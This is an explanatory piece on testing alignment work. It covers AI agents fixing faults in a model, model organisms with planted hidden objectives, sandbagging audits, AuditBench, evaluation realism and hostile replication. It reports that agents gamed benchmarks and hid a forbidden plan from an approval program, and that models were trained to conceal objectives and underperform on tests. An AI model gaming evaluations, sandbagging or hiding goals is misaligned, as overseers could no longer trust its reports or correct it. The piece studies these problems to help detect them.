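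In an early experiment closer to what developers hope to do, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix ten faults in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score in automated audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 training examples, while one published recipe for open models uses about 300,000. However, the unfinished model had already had some alignment training, and the audits covered the same ten faults.

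Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive the extensive further training on other tasks that developers routinely do. Ulcer researchers faced a similar problem, because many ulcers that had healed after ten weeks returned within a year. Fixing one fault can also make another worse. Consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when irrelevant parts of a request change, can reduce sycophancy, but according to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) it can strengthen bad tendencies the model already has.

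A monitoring program flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it had imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the program that approved methods. None of the 39 became a reported result. But Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the suspected cases, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that a copy of the same model recognized. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

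The largest gap is faults that nobody has measured. An agent that works by improving scores cannot address a fault that has no benchmark, either because the fault is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Some faults may also appear only during days of independent work, and half-hour training runs are of little use for those.

### Finding a fault that somebody planted

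Hidden objectives are difficult to measure because researchers rarely know whether a model has one. To get around this, they can deliberately train a fault into a model and ask other people to find it without telling them what it is. They call the altered model a model organism, after the mice and flies used in biology.

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only question the model as an outside user would, did not. Later that year, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a rebuilt version for other researchers to test their methods on (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

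*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder game, led by the UK's AI Security Institute. A model sandbags when it hides an ability during a test so that it looks less dangerous than it is. One team prepared two models that sandbagged and three harmless ones with odd habits meant to confuse the investigators. A second team spent 160 working hours trying to tell them apart and classified only one of the five correctly, accusing all three harmless models. It then had another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, and got two right. Guessing would have got two or three right on average.

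Training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. A single correct example of the task brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer could give this training to every model without testing first, as doctors could have given antibiotics to nearly every patient with a duodenal ulcer. But both sandbagging models came from the same base model and had learned to underperform unless a password was present. Taylor and colleagues warn that a system that worked out for itself when to underperform might resist this training.

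In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was correct.

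| Audit | Auditors and methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model with a hidden objective, 2025 | Four human teams with different access | 3 of 4 teams found it |
| Five models, two of them sandbagging, first phase | One human team: conversation and reading internal activity | 1 of 5 classified correctly |
| The same five models, second phase | The same team, now also able to train the models | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
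| AuditBench, all models | AI agent, conversation only | Found in 35.5% of runs |
| AuditBench, all models | AI agent with the best tool | Found in 58.0% of runs |
| AuditBench, easiest type of model | AI agent, average over all tools | Found in 51.3% of runs |
| AuditBench, hardest type of model | AI agent, average over all tools | Found in 22.2% of runs |

The easiest and hardest types had the same 14 behaviours but differed in how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour and trained the model not to reveal it. On the hardest type, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with conversation alone. One tool, which alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed the false leads.

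A planted fault can be easier to find than a natural one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the internal activity of 33 models before and after special training. The difference often revealed the subject of the training, even while the model was reading unrelated web pages. A model trained to love cats, for example, showed traces of words such as "cat" and "kitty". An AI agent with this information was more than 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only question the model. Adding unrelated text to the training mostly removed the traces.

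The training can also damage a model in ways that make a fault harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked 80 published models and found that their written reasoning differed noticeably from the original model's. They then planted the same faults with a gentler training method. One common tool, which reads a model's developing answer from its middle layers, improved most on the models that had recovered most of their general ability. The damaged models had made the tool look worse than it was.

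Taylor and colleagues add that a team trying to fool investigators may produce models that are harder to catch than any that go wrong by accident. Tests on planted faults could therefore overstate or understate how well an audit method works on natural faults, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on many kinds of planted fault, because nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble.

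This uncertainty limits how reassuring a clean audit can be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system has a hidden objective, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If natural faults are about as easy to find as the average planted fault was with the best tool (58%), the chance falls to about 4.5%. If they resemble the hardest planted type (22%), it falls to about 8%. The 2025 game showed that people with the right access can find a hidden objective of that kind, but not which of these detection rates applies to a system nobody has tampered with.

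In AuditBench, the agent also knew that every model had a hidden behavior. A real auditor doesn't know this, and the game with harmless models shows how much harder auditing is without that knowledge.

Planted faults also rarely depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested, while a scheming system would look for signs of a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) notes that an automated audit is a simulation, and that its results are weaker evidence if the model knows it is being watched. Its remedy includes asking the model under test which of the auditor's possible next moves looks most like real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each test from a real coding session, which the auditor then continues. Both methods make a test harder to recognize, but neither creates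 a real opportunity to do serious harm, so a system waiting for one would still have no reason to act.

### Judging research whose answer is already known

Deciding whether a new system is safe also requires judging what a large body of research shows overall. A benchmark score doesn't measure that skill, and finding a planted fault tests only part of it. Bowkis and colleagues, who argued that an overall safety assessment could be confidently wrong, suggest measuring that skill on questions with known answers.

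Bowkis and colleagues first suggest testing an AI system on completed studies it has never seen. Asking a current model whether suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives would be a poor test, because its training data includes the CAST result. But if a study finished after the model's training data ends, researchers can give the model the design and earlier evidence, ask what the study found, and check the answer. They can also ask how confident the model is. If it gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, a safety assessment that relied on its judgement would be badly overconfident. New models have seen nearly all completed studies, so Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing weaker models with older training data.

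The other suggestion uses tasks that experts can grade but novices can't. Researchers could give novices an AI assistant or a new way of reviewing, such as a debate between two AI systems, and see how often the novices reach the experts' verdict. The novices stand in for human reviewers who have to judge research beyond human understanding.

Bowkis and colleagues also want to test whether AI systems can combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other, for example by scoring the systems' estimates on groups of related events with known outcomes. Researchers could also have one team use AI to help hide errors in a collection of papers, then count how many a second team finds.

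Earlier AI models could supply more known answers. Chen and colleagues propose training a forecaster to predict which faults a new generation of models will have, using only what people knew about the generation before it. Researchers can check its predictions for past generations, whose faults are already known. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict misalignment from training data, using an AI auditor that reads a set of training examples, lists the patterns that could teach a model to misbehave, and estimates how common each one is. A good forecaster would help with faults that lack benchmarks, but only if new faults arise in roughly the way old ones did.

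All these tests depend on the known answer being right. In 1955, a researcher who used Palmer's biopsies as the known answer would have marked down any system that expected bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients. A set of completed studies contains some errors of this kind, and a system that avoided them would lose points. The tests also leave out questions that nobody has been able to settle, such as whether a much more capable system will behave safely. And a method that helps novices match experts closes a gap that may be much smaller than the one between experts and a superintelligence.

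### Paying people to attack the result

Navaie proposes that at least one independent team should try to refute each major safety claim. He calls this hostile replication because the team would assume the claim is wrong and look for the conditions under which it fails. Independence matters because, in the drug research that Danchev and colleagues studied, papers that shared an author almost never disagreed.

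Such checks seem to be rare in alignment research, though the evidence is thin. The pilot study found no independent check in ten papers. Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers on several research practices, from 0 for absent to 2 for fully met, and writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers. But his own figures are 0.75 for four papers on training from human feedback, 0 for two on adversarial testing and 1 for each of the other two. The average is about 0.6, so some of the papers made a partial effort. He did most of the scoring himself, and a second person checked only three papers.

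Some outside checks happen, mostly where researchers have published their models. Wang and colleagues, at Northeastern University, could examine other people's model organisms because anyone can download them. Anyone with a graphics processor can rerun Chen and colleagues' main experiments, since the code, the benchmarks and the small models are public. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Opus 4.8 because only Anthropic has the unfinished version. The rebuilt hidden-objective model made the original game available to everyone, but Marks and Treutlein worked on both versions, so the rebuilt one is not an independent check.

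A developer that pays for hostile replication bears the cost and the delay while its competitors carry on. Navaie thinks few developers will volunteer for this, and suggests three ways to change the incentive:

- Conferences and journals could refuse safety papers that lack an outside attempt at refutation.
- Funders could set aside 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for teams that propose credible ways to refute prominent claims.
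- Regulators and government buyers could require the evidence.

A funder with $10 million a year for safety research would set aside $500,000 to $1 million. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, that would buy roughly 3,300 to 6,700 hours, or two to three and a half people for a year, before computing costs. This is enough to challenge a few important claims each year but not a whole literature. Navaie would choose some of the claims by lottery, so that developers cannot steer checkers away from their weakest work. Where publishing a model or a method would be dangerous, vetted checkers could examine it in private.

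Experience in medicine suggests that public money will have to pay for much of this, since industry alone funded few of the trials that overturned established treatments. The sandbagging game fits this pattern because a government institute led it. Navaie's code has not been tested as a whole, and he says its benefits will remain unproven until a conference, funder or developer adopts it and compares the results with current practice.

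Even a well-paid hostile team can only attack a system that exists. If a developer claims its methods will also work on a much more capable successor, the team can look for flaws in the argument and failures in today's models. If the team shares a mistaken assumption with the developer, it would probably miss the same flaw.
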